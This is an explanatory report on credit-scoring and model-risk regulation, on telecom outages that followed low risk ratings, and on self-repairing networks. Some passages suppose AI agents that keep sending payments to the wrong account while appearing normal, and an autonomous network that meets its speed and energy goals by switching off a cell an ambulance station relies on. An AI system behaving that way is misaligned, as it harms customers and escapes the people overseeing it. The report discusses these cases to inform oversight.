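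In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular stating that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for an adverse decision. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The bureau can withdraw such guidance quickly, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give specific reasons is more secure because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

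The rules against indirect discrimination are much less secure. Under the "effects test", a neutral criterion could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender either had no sufficient business reason for it or could have used a less harmful alternative. In April 2025 an executive order made such cases a low priority for federal agencies, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the test from Regulation B. The statute still prohibits deliberate discrimination. But a learned model can produce unequal results that nobody intended, and a letter listing four reasons won't reveal this to the applicant.

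### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its report in March 2021.

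The department examined the bank's records and its data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. In the complaints it reviewed, the bank could point to differences in the individuals' credit histories, debts or incomes. Many couples had assumed that shared finances meant equal credit, but someone who uses a spouse's card as an additional cardholder may have much less credit history of her own. The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had increased suspicion.

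A couple can compare two credit limits, but only an investigator with access to the bank's files can compare thousands of men and women with similar finances. That comparison is far better evidence of how the bank treated women than a handful of angry posts. The investigation took 16 months and covered one lender's decisions in one state over a limited period. If the bank changed its model the following week, the finding would not automatically apply to the new one.

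The inquiry also could not show that the factors themselves were fair. In an invented example, a lender approves 80% of people with a long credit history and 50% of those with a short one, regardless of sex. If 60% of the men have long histories but only 40% of the women do, the lender approves 68% of the men and 62% of the women. A reviewer who compares people with equal histories will find no difference between the sexes, but the overall six-point gap remains. Whether the lender has to justify that gap depends on the effects test.

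## US bank guidance on model risk: what the 2026 revision covers and leaves out

A lender can give an applicant accurate reasons for a refusal even if its scoring model is badly wrong about who repays. Finding such faults is mainly the bank's job. The US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) advise banks on how to do it. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter text that does not cover most hand-written rules or any language-model agents.

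### Model risk and the 2011 guidance

Model risk is the risk of harm, chiefly financial loss, from relying on a model. OCC (2011) attributed it to decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused". A score that predicts loan default is incorrect if faulty records have distorted its weights. A bank misuses a sound score if it developed the score for salaried workers but applies it to students.

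The main safeguard in the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, was effective challenge. The Federal Reserve's covering letter described this as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. For example, a competent analyst who finds a fault may have no influence if they report to the model's developer, and an analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model on time has the wrong incentives.

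The 2026 revision is much less detailed than the earlier guidance. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, lists passages that the agencies have dropped or condensed, which covered separate reporting lines, pay, yearly policy reviews and checks of computer code.

The 2026 revision also drops the discussion of override analysis, which is a loss for human oversight. The 2011 guidance called for banks to track cases in which staff went against a model. Under that guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, were a sign that the model needed work.

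Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whose scores were too low for approval, and the scoring model predicts that 30 of them will default. If 31 do, the officers' judgement has added nothing, but if only 12 do, the officers probably know something that the model leaves out. The developers should then find out what it is. This method can't test overrides in which officers refuse applicants whose scores were high enough, because those applicants have no loan to repay. Banks can still do this analysis, but the agencies no longer describe it.

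### What counts as a model, and how much it matters

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), the agencies' joint text of 17 April 2026, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, does not count. Deterministic rule-based processes, which always give the same output for the same input, count only if one of those theories underlies their design or use. The agencies don't say how complicated a method must be to count as "complex", a condition that Orrick notes is new.

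How much checking a model needs depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, complexity and data quality. Materiality combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the model) with purpose (what the bank uses it for).

For example, a bank might use the same scoring formula to choose who receives a leaflet and to approve $2 billion of loans. The formula has the same inherent risk in both uses, but an error in the loan decisions could cost far more. The bank would need to review the loan model much more rigorously, but it could treat the leaflet model as immaterial, keep it on a list and watch for changes in its use.

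The agencies also advise banks to consider models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. Separate reviews of American Express's two linked programs, for example, could miss an error that passed from one to the other.

The revision keeps effective challenge, but now defines it as requiring expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. It moves incentives to a passage on conflicts of interest between the staff who develop models and those who validate them. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They have a point, since a separate department can do careless work. But an examiner needs more time and expertise to judge the rigour of a review than to check a reporting line, which takes minutes.

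### Validating a default score

Validation has three parts in the new guidance, and a default score shows what each can find.

The first is *conceptual soundness*. Reviewers examine the score's design, assumptions and choice of data. They might ask whether three years of records from a period of low unemployment are enough to predict defaults in a recession. When a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others.

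*Outcomes analysis* compares the estimates with what happened. In this invented example, a bank made 10,000 loans and waited a year.

| Score band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 60 (1%) | 58 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 127 |
| Low | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 175 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 360 |

If borrowers default independently of one another, the total should have a standard deviation of about 17. An excess of 60 is more than three times that, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it. Nearly all of the excess is in the lowest band, where 17.5% defaulted instead of 12%. The score still ranks the bands correctly, so it would be adequate for deciding which files to read first, but a bank that set its interest rates assuming 12% would lose money. Borrowers don't default independently in a recession, however, so the reviewers would have to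 find out whether the model or the economy had caused the excess.

In the third part, *ongoing monitoring*, the bank looks for changes that could make a model less accurate, such as new products, different customers or a different market. Defaults can take a year to appear, but a bank can see within weeks that a much larger share of its applicants are self-employed than in the data used to build the score. It can then adjust the output, recalibrate the model or replace it.

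A bank normally validates a model before using it. If the bank urgently needs to start earlier, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Aviation authorities are much less willing to let a system into service before the evidence is complete.

The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers. Outcomes analysis is especially valuable for credit scores a bank buys, because the bank can compare the scores with its own customers' repayments even if the supplier keeps the weights secret.

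### How much force the guidance has

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may also need it if they use many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking. According to Orrick, the previous threshold was $1 billion.

Even the largest banks don't have to follow the 2026 guidance. It sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, regulators may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is worded slightly more carefully, stating that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism.

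If an examiner finds that a large bank has never compared the score it uses to predict defaults with actual defaults, the examiner can't criticise the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. The examiner would have to argue that the omission was unsafe or unsound, or had led to a breach of law. That argument is easy to make after heavy losses but harder in the first year, when the bank is still profitable and a correction would do the most good.

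The agencies had some reason to loosen the old approach. Orrick reports complaints that examiners and banks applied the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. A small bank that pays consultants to revalidate a minor model every year may be spending money it should use to check its loans. But the agencies could have reduced that burden by relying on materiality, without also promising the largest banks that ignoring the guidance would bring no criticism.

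The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which now come under the general principles.

### Three invented systems

| System | Covered by SR 26-2? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-written rule blocks any card used in two distant countries within an hour | No | It is a fixed rule with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
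| A score estimates the probability of default from past loans | Yes | It uses statistics to produce a quantitative estimate |
| A language-model agent reads loan applications and drafts approvals and refusals | No | A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI |

The score stays within the guidance if it becomes a neural network or a model of many decision trees, because the agencies include AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The guidance may not cover a very simple score. The three-weight fraud formula from the start of the report is statistical, but a bank could argue that it isn't complex.

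The card rule could also be a borderline case if analysts chose the one-hour limit by fitting it to fraud records, because its design would then rest on statistics. But a single threshold is hardly complex, and it outputs a block rather than an estimate. NYNEX's MAX is similarly hard to classify because experts wrote its rules and Opti-Max then used data to tune the numbers.

Large expert systems may fall outside the guidance even when they are hard to understand and make important decisions. The Authorizer's Assistant, for example, had about 35,000 rules. If it consisted only of experts' judgements, it would probably not meet the guidance's definition of a model, while a simple statistical score could. That difference is hard to justify in terms of risk. Outcomes analysis would suit large expert systems well, and the agencies recommend it for testing the expert judgement in a model's design.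 Orrick expects banks to reconsider which simple rule-based tools belong in their model inventories.

The omission of AI agents is the most troubling. Suppose an agent misreads a $38,000 payslip as $83,000, enters that figure into the bank's default score, and drafts an approval based on the result. The score itself works correctly. Its validator should consider the quality of its inputs, but the guidance doesn't cover the agent that misread the payslip. If the bank replaced the score with the agent, the whole loan decision would fall outside SR 26-2, although applicants would keep their legal right to specific reasons for a refusal.

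### Why the agencies left out generative AI

The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic systems because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they say that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The exclusion therefore doesn't mean that the agencies consider these systems safe or that a bank may leave them uncontrolled.

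Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a fuller explanation in a speech on 1 May, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) reproduces. She said supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance in ways nobody intended, and new technologies might need a different approach. She wanted other governance practices to support the adoption of these technologies in ways that encourage innovation. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports her view that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

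There is a good technical argument for treating agents separately. Comparing 300 predicted defaults with 360 actual ones depends on the same model having scored all 10,000 loans. A language model can give different answers to the same application, and its supplier may change it mid-year, so a test in January may reveal little about the system used in June.

But this only means that testing has to change. The bank can still state what the agent is for, list it in an inventory, and have an independent expert try to break it. The agencies could have said that these principles still apply. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises them for leaving bankers to work out the problems of agentic AI on their own. It also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks,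 and a large percentage rise is easy to reach from a small starting number.

Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, says banks must still address the risks. This agrees with the agencies' footnote, so the dispute is over how much help banks should get and what examiners can do if a bank's controls are poor. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more optimistic about examiners' existing tools.

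In April the OCC said that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. A separate FDIC request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, concerns examinations of banks' information technology rather than model risk. In it, the FDIC asks how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of new tools from controlled experiments, which is relevant to agents.

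### What examiners ask in the meantime

Examiners are already questioning banks about AI, without waiting for the results of an inquiry. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 Reuters report, says the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the questions included how banks limit AI agents, whether people take part in key decisions, and how a bank can shut an agent down. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent.

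On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these questions, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework considers seven factors: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well anyone can explain the system, and where the system came from. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. Tier 4 is for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances.

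This is a better basis than the April definition because it starts from what a system can do. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the OCC's example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The example partly makes up for the April definition's exclusion of hand-written rules, although the framework concentrates on generative and agentic systems.

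The OCC also distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A loan officer is "in the loop" when approving each of the agent's drafts before the bank sends it, and "on the loop" when the agent sends its own decisions while the officer watches and can stop it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that in either role the reviewer needs expertise, information, authority and the capacity to act. An officer with 120 drafts to approve in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. That may be enough to check the income against the payslip, but not to reconsider the whole application, and an examiner could reasonably ask which the bank expects.

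For agents that take actions, the framework suggests narrow permissions, limits on the number of actions, and tested ways to stop the agents and compensate customers. It notes that an agent can cause harm while appearing to run normally. For example, a monitor that checks only whether the software is online would miss an agent that keeps sending payments to the wrong account.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It covers only banks the OCC supervises. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own set of questions and risk tiers. That figure is a share of the number of banks, and many state-chartered banks are small.

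### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, takes a broader view of models. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024, mainly to banks that are allowed to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA counts methods with qualitative outputs as models, so a system that produces a written recommendation can qualify. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions. The card rule would probably be too simple to need such controls, but a rule base the size of American Express's would be a strong candidate for them.

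Independent validation is one of the five principles in the UK's SS1/23, under which a named senior manager should be responsible for the bank's model risk framework. The 2026 US guidance is more flexible on both points. The British approach makes it easier to establish who should have acted when a model fails, though a named manager can still approve a poor validation.

In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that would apply to all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. Institutions would list their AI uses and assess each by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The guidelines would cover the loan-drafting agent. The proposal suggests that a regulator can include a fast-changing technology by setting general duties and letting institutions choose the tests.

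### How often AI decides alone

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024 and found that 55% of the firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The 2% is a share of AI uses, so the share of firms that let AI decide without a person may be higher. If each firm had 20 uses and the autonomous ones were spread at random, about a third of firms would have at least one. The firms also classified their own systems, and a use with a human reviewer counts as less than fully autonomous even if the reviewer approves everything.

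The survey is too old to show how many firms use agents in 2026. More recent evidence is mostly news reporting. CNA reported that banks were moving from virtual assistants to uses such as credit underwriting, and Khaleej Times that banks were competing to adopt agents. A new survey would be more useful if it asked what each agent may do without approval and how often staff reject its work.

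## The 2022 Rogers outage: a risk score that lowered the level of review

American regulators advise banks to review a model more rigorously when more depends on it. Telephone companies similarly give riskier network changes a closer review, and some use software to rate each change's risk. On 8 July 2022, engineers at the Canadian carrier Rogers made a change that the company's algorithm had rated "low" risk, and more than 12 million customers lost phone and internet services.

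The CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator, hired the consultancy Xona Partners to find out what caused the outage. Its report, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), is detailed, although the public version leaves out many technical details and figures that Rogers wanted to keep confidential.

### How a carrier approves a network change

Carriers constantly replace equipment, update software and edit the settings of the machines that direct network traffic. An engineer planning a change typically fills in a ticket that lists the equipment, the commands and a way to undo them. Colleagues check the plan, someone approves it, and staff carry it out at night in a "maintenance window", when a short interruption would affect few people. Afterwards they check that the network still works.

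No carrier has enough experts to examine every change in depth, so it needs a way to pick out the dangerous ones, such as a risk score. At Rogers, a change rated "high" required additional scrutiny, approval from higher levels of the organisation and a laboratory test before staff made it on the live network. A change rated "low" required none of these steps.

The score was therefore a decision-support system that set the amount of human oversight. A loan officer who reads the file may notice that a credit score is wrong, but when a change-risk score is too low, the senior engineers who might have noticed never see the ticket. The error can go uncaught even without automation bias.

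### The sixth of seven phases

Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carries traffic between its regions and to the internet and other carriers. It had divided the work into seven phases over several weeks. The algorithm rated the first change "high" risk and the following ones "medium". Earlier successes lowered the score, and by the sixth phase the rating was "low".

That phase changed the distribution routers, which connect the core to the parts of the network closer to customers. Routers use lists of routes to determine where to send data. They get routes to other companies' networks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and Rogers used another protocol, OSPF, to share routes inside its own network. A filter on the distribution routers controlled which BGP routes passed into OSPF. Engineers normally want only a small fraction of BGP routes to pass.

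At 4:43 a.m. Rogers staff deleted the filter while cleaning up the configuration. The distribution routers then passed their full BGP tables into OSPF and on to the core routers, which ran out of memory and processing power. The core began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 it could no longer carry traffic.

Engineers usually diagnose routers remotely, over a separate management network. Rogers' management network depended on the core that had failed, so technicians had to travel to the equipment. Many staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet, so they had trouble reaching one another. The company took nearly five hours to begin sending other carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites. At 6:00 its chief technology officer was warning his counterparts at Bell and Telus about possible cyberattacks.

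Rogers had made several changes that night, and its incident team suspected two of them. Technicians at first concentrated on the core routers, where the symptoms were, and lacked the error logs that would have let them look elsewhere. They took about 14 hours to trace the problem to the distribution routers. A "low" risk rating might also make a change seem an unlikely cause, though there is no evidence that this happened at Rogers.

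According to Xona Partners, the outage lasted about 26 hours, from 4:58 a.m. on 8 July to 7:00 a.m. the next day, with services returning gradually from the first evening. It also stopped Interac, the network that many Canadians use for electronic payments.

### Calls to 9-1-1

A large proportion of Rogers customers could not reach 9-1-1. A mobile phone that finds no signal from its own carrier can place an emergency call through another carrier. But Rogers' radio masts were still working, so most phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call. Some calls got through on the older 2G and 3G networks when the core network briefly came back, and some newer phones switched to another carrier automatically.

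The public version of the assessment omits the share of emergency calls that succeeded. Rogers had no count of failed emergency calls from landlines. Some wireless callers redialled or rang 9-1-1 to test their phones, so even a complete count of failed calls would not show how many people needed help.

Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks, and it issued its first public message 15 minutes later. In its messages, Rogers did not explain that removing the SIM card could let a phone use another network for an emergency call. Public emergency alerts could not reach its wireless customers.

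### What five successes can show

Rogers' formula is not public, but a simple invented one would produce the same pattern. In this example, a change to core routing starts at 80 points and loses 10 for each earlier phase that succeeded. A score above 70 is "high", 30 or below is "low", and anything in between is "medium". The first phase scores 80 and is "high", the second to fifth are "medium", and the sixth scores 30 and is "low", regardless of what it changes.

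Counting past successes when scoring risk makes sense if the work is repetitive. If a carrier installs the same software on 200 identical routers and the first 50 installations go well, the next one probably needs less attention. The sixth phase at Rogers was different because it removed a safeguard.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a phase can fail for two reasons. The first is a flaw in the team's general procedure. Before the work starts, there is a 20% chance of such a flaw, which would make each phase fail half the time. The second is that the sixth phase, unlike the earlier ones, deletes a filter, which has a 10% chance of causing a failure on its own.

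| Risk that the sixth phase fails | Before the first phase | After five successes |
|---|---|---|
| From a flawed procedure | 10% | 0.4% |
| From deleting the filter | 10% | 10% |
| From either | 19% | 10.3% |

A team with a flawed procedure would complete five phases without a failure only once in 32 attempts, so the successes are good evidence that the procedure is sound. The total risk falls by almost half from 19%, but even a thousand more successes could not bring it below 10%, because they are not evidence about the filter. An algorithm that attributed the whole 19% to the procedure would now put the risk at about 1%.

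Five successful phases were also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all seven phases had been alike, five successes would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 45%.

Earlier successes also don't reduce the damage that a failure would do. A change with a 1% chance of cutting off 12 million customers would cut off 120,000 on average, the same as a change that is certain to cut off a medium-sized city. Xona Partners similarly criticised the downgrade for not accounting for the danger of changing BGP policy in a way that affects the core. The industry normally treats such changes as high-risk and tests them in a laboratory, however well the previous work went.

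### What the score caused and what the network's design caused

The algorithm removed the requirement for checks that might have stopped someone from deleting the filter, though it is uncertain how well those checks would have worked. Rogers' process already included an audit of the settings in each change, and that audit missed the error. A laboratory test could also have missed it if the test routers held too few routes to cause a flood. The extra approval was perhaps more likely to catch the error, since a routing specialist who sees that a filter is about to be removed will probably ask what it was for.

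One deleted filter could do so much damage because Rogers had not limited the number of routes that the distribution routers passed on or the number that the core routers accepted. Both limits were known safeguards, and Xona Partners concluded that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure. With such a limit, the risk score would have been just as wrong, but the consequences would probably have been minor.

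Two other design choices, which a correct risk score would not have changed, made the outage wider and longer. Wireless and wired services shared one core, so both failed together. The management network failed with them, which is a large part of why Rogers took 14 hours to find the mistake.

Xona Partners nevertheless say that the outage did not result from a design flaw in the core network. They mean its general layout, which is common among large carriers and saves money. They describe the missing overload limit as a failure of change management in one place and as a design choice in another. The second description fits better, because the core was exposed to a flood of routes from any cause.

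They also argue that careful change management would be the most effective way to avoid a similar outage. A limit built into the routers looks more dependable against another flood of routes, since it works even if everyone has misjudged the change. Careful review matters more for failures that no such limit prevents.

### AT&T in 2024 and Optus in 2025

AT&T Mobility's outage in the United States on 22 February 2024 began three minutes after a network change at 2:42 a.m., according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. It lasted at least 12 hours and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 attempts to reach 911, as TelecomLead's *FCC Releases Report on February 2024 Nationwide AT&T Wireless Service Outage* reports. The investigation by the FCC, the US telecom regulator, is titled *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage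 Report and Findings*. AT&T had installed a wrongly configured network element without the review by a colleague that its own procedures required, and the FCC also found its laboratory testing inadequate. As at Rogers, the network's design then made the failure worse, because another part of the network had no controls to contain the error and disconnected every user, according to Converge Digest's *Network configuration error blamed for AT&T wireless outage*. Engineers reversed the change in about two hours, but so many phones then tried to reconnect at once that they overwhelmed the registration systems, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet*. Rogers had avoided this problem in 2022 by letting phones back on gradually, a lesson from its own outage the year before.

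On 18 September 2025, Nokia, a contractor for the Australian carrier Optus, locked a gateway to prepare for a firewall upgrade but did not divert the traffic. Three peer reviews had failed to catch the missing diversion. Nokia had also rated the work "urgent" and "no impact", which let it bypass a deeper engineering review. Nobody had flagged the equipment as high-risk, so the change did not go to the senior board that examines dangerous changes. Ordinary calls soon went through by another path, but most calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not. Kerry Schott's independent review, described in TelSoc's *News and Events*, found that only 150 of 605 emergency call attempts connected during the outage of almost 14 hours. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the outage was linked to two deaths.

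Nokia's rating was apparently a human judgement, not an algorithm's output, but it lowered the level of review just as the score at Rogers did. The record of earlier work was also misleading, as it was at Rogers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, points out that 15 of the 18 planned firewall upgrades had already succeeded. But none of the six earlier upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolating the equipment. This time an engineer who had doubts about the procedure isolated the equipment as a precaution, which blocked the calls.

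Schott blamed a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the work correctly followed a procedure that others had chosen and reviewed, and that Schott's review never explains why the ratings seemed reasonable at the time. This is a good objection, because telling staff to be more careful will not help much if the rating process never makes them ask what is different about this change. It is less convincing as a defence of what happened afterwards, when Nokia dismissed an early alert as a side effect of the planned work and Optus did not investigate another. Five customers rang Optus to say they could not reach Triple Zero, and staff following a script escalated none of the calls.

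### What the companies and regulators changed

Rogers installed overload protection on its routers, built a separate management network and gave its incident teams SIM cards from other carriers. It also began to separate its wireless and wired cores, at an expected cost of C$261 million.

Rogers also replaced the risk algorithm. The new one considers more factors and would have rated the 2022 change "high". This is weak evidence that it works, because Rogers designed it after the outage, and an algorithm that rated every change "high" would have given the same result. Xona Partners call the new algorithm complex and say it "could only be judged when put to the test". A better test would run it on several years of past changes and count the harmful ones it rated "low" and the harmless ones it rated "high".

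The new method could repeat the old mistake because it lowers a change's risk rating after laboratory testing. This is reasonable if the laboratory closely resembles the live network, but if it doesn't, a success under different conditions will again reduce the score.

Outsiders can't check how likely this is, because the public version of the assessment omits the algorithm's two steps. Vaxination informatique, a participant in the proceeding, asked in August 2024 for the passages Rogers had withheld, according to the CRTC's *General Information* page on the case. Rogers has a fair claim to keep details of its routers from attackers, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how much weight the company gives to earlier successes.

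The CRTC mostly relied on Rogers to carry out the recommendations. Writing on the regulator's behalf in *Staff Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, Wright told the company to explain in detail any recommendation it did not intend to follow. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) concluded that Rogers had addressed the cause of the outage and noted that the company had confirmed implementing all the measures. A separate rule requires carriers to notify the CRTC of an outage within two hours, according to Global News. Rogers took more than six and a half hours in 2022. The rule may bring help sooner, but it does not affect how carriers approve changes.

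In the United States, the FCC referred the AT&T case to its enforcement bureau, according to the Star-Advertiser's *FCC* (2024). It also reminded carriers of existing best practices for planning, testing and validating changes, most of them about a decade old or older. Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says* reports that AT&T now blocks maintenance work until someone confirms that the required peer review is complete. This check would have caught AT&T's omission. It would not have helped Optus, where the reviews were complete, and it would help against an error like Rogers' only if review were required regardless of the risk score.

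Australia has gone furthest with penalties. In July 2026 its communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of the emergency call rules. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach (ACMA, 2026), or about A$251 million in total. ACMA had earlier ordered Optus to supply information about its response to outages and its testing before system changes (ACMA, *Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026). A wider government review of the law on Triple Zero is due to report by March 2027 (Department of Infrastructure, *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review*).

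None of these measures appears to set a standard for how carriers calculate change-risk scores or to require them to check the scores against results. Heavy penalties give a carrier a strong reason to avoid outages, but one that trusts its scores may not question them. Regulators could ask carriers to compare their ratings with what happened, as banks do with default scores. They could also require a full review of a random sample of "low" changes. For a carrier that made 2,000 such changes a year, reviewing one in 20 would add 100 reviews, about two a week. This would rarely catch the one change that is about to bring down the network, but it could reveal that the algorithm regularly underrates a certain kind of change, such as the removal of a filter. Such checks would be even more useful where software also makes the changes.

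## Telecom networks that diagnose and repair themselves

At Rogers, software rated the risk of a change, but engineers chose and made the change. Some carriers now let software diagnose certain faults and fix them by changing the network's settings. Unlike NYNEX's MAX, which could not change the network, such software can cut off customers whose service was working.

### One fault in the repair loop

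A self-repairing network repeats a cycle of collecting alarms and measurements, finding the cause of a problem, choosing a remedy, applying it and checking the result. If the check fails, the network can undo the change, try something else or alert an engineer.

*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first two steps. A phone in a moving car has to switch from one radio cell to the next, which engineers call a handover. The phone is using cell 919 when its download speed falls from 600 megabits per second to almost nothing. After it switches to cell 737, the speed rises above 1,000 within a few seconds.

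A language model checks eight possible causes against the phone's speed and signal readings and the settings of nearby cells, such as antenna tilt. The car was travelling at 34 km/h at most, so it was not going too fast for a good connection. The phone was less than 100 metres from the mast, so distance was not the problem. Only one handover took place, so the phone was not bouncing between cells. The model's diagnosis is that the phone should have switched to cell 737 sooner.

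The published example ends there, and the continuation below is invented. Suppose cell 919 hands a phone over to a neighbouring cell only when that cell's signal is at least 6 decibels stronger. The system could send cell 919 a new threshold of 3 decibels. For the next hour, it would compare download speeds, dropped calls and handovers with their usual levels.

It has to check all of these because the remedy can cause a new fault. If the threshold is too low, phones near the boundary switch back and forth between the two cells, and these frequent handovers are another of the eight causes of slow downloads. A system that checked only whether phones left cell 919 earlier would miss this fault and record a success.

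Carriers have traditionally found the causes of faults with fault trees, sets of rules that engineers write by hand. Sana and colleagues say each new kind of fault often needs its own tree. Language models attract carriers partly because they can handle many kinds of fault and explain their answers in words, although the researchers concede that the models are often less consistent and precise than rules.

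### Six levels of autonomy

TM Forum, an industry body for telecom companies and their suppliers, grades the autonomy of networks from 0 to 5. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, the grade depends on who performs five tasks: noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, doing it, and setting the goal ("intent"). The mobile standards body 3GPP has a similar scheme, and its *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* assigns each task to people, the system or both.

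| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own | Everything, with ordinary tools |
| 1 | Carries out specified changes and collects some of the data | Analyse and decide |
| 2 | Carries out changes and helps to monitor and analyse | Decide |
| 3 | Monitors, carries out changes and helps to analyse and decide | Oversee decisions and set goals |
| 4 | Monitors, analyses, decides and acts | Share in setting goals |
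| 5 | Everything, including setting goals | Nothing routine |

At Level 4, an engineer might tell the system to keep download speeds above 600 megabits per second without using more electricity than last month. The system would decide which thresholds to change and which cells to switch off at night. Level 4 does not require a person to approve each action, although a carrier may still require approval.

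Setting the goal is hard because the system may sacrifice anything the goal leaves out. In this example, it could save electricity by switching off a lightly used cell that an ambulance station depends on. Every step of the loop would have worked as designed, and the speed and electricity figures would look fine.

A level applies to a particular function, such as repairing radio faults or planning capacity. A carrier that reports "a Level 4 use case" may therefore run most of its network at Level 2 or 3.

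### Who claims Level 4

Until 2025, most claims rested on operators' self-assessments with TM Forum's evaluation tool. TM Forum's *Validated Progress, Proven Value* (2025) reported that more than 30 operators had used the tool, and announced a service to check their results independently. Denmark's TDC NET was the first operator to pass this check, which covered energy saving in its radio network.

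| Operator | Function | Level | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica (Spain, Germany and Brazil) | 12 uses, including planning capacity, repairing the 5G core in Brazil and checking software changes | 4, at the end of 2025 | Telefónica itself |
| China Mobile | Several, including radio faults | "Nearing" 4, in June 2025 | China Mobile itself |
| DNB (Malaysia) | Maintaining 5G service quality; three of five categories of radio fault | 4, in October 2025 and in 2026 | TM Forum |
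| China Unicom | Faults in the core network | 3.8, in November 2026 | CAICT, a Chinese government institute, with validation by TM Forum |

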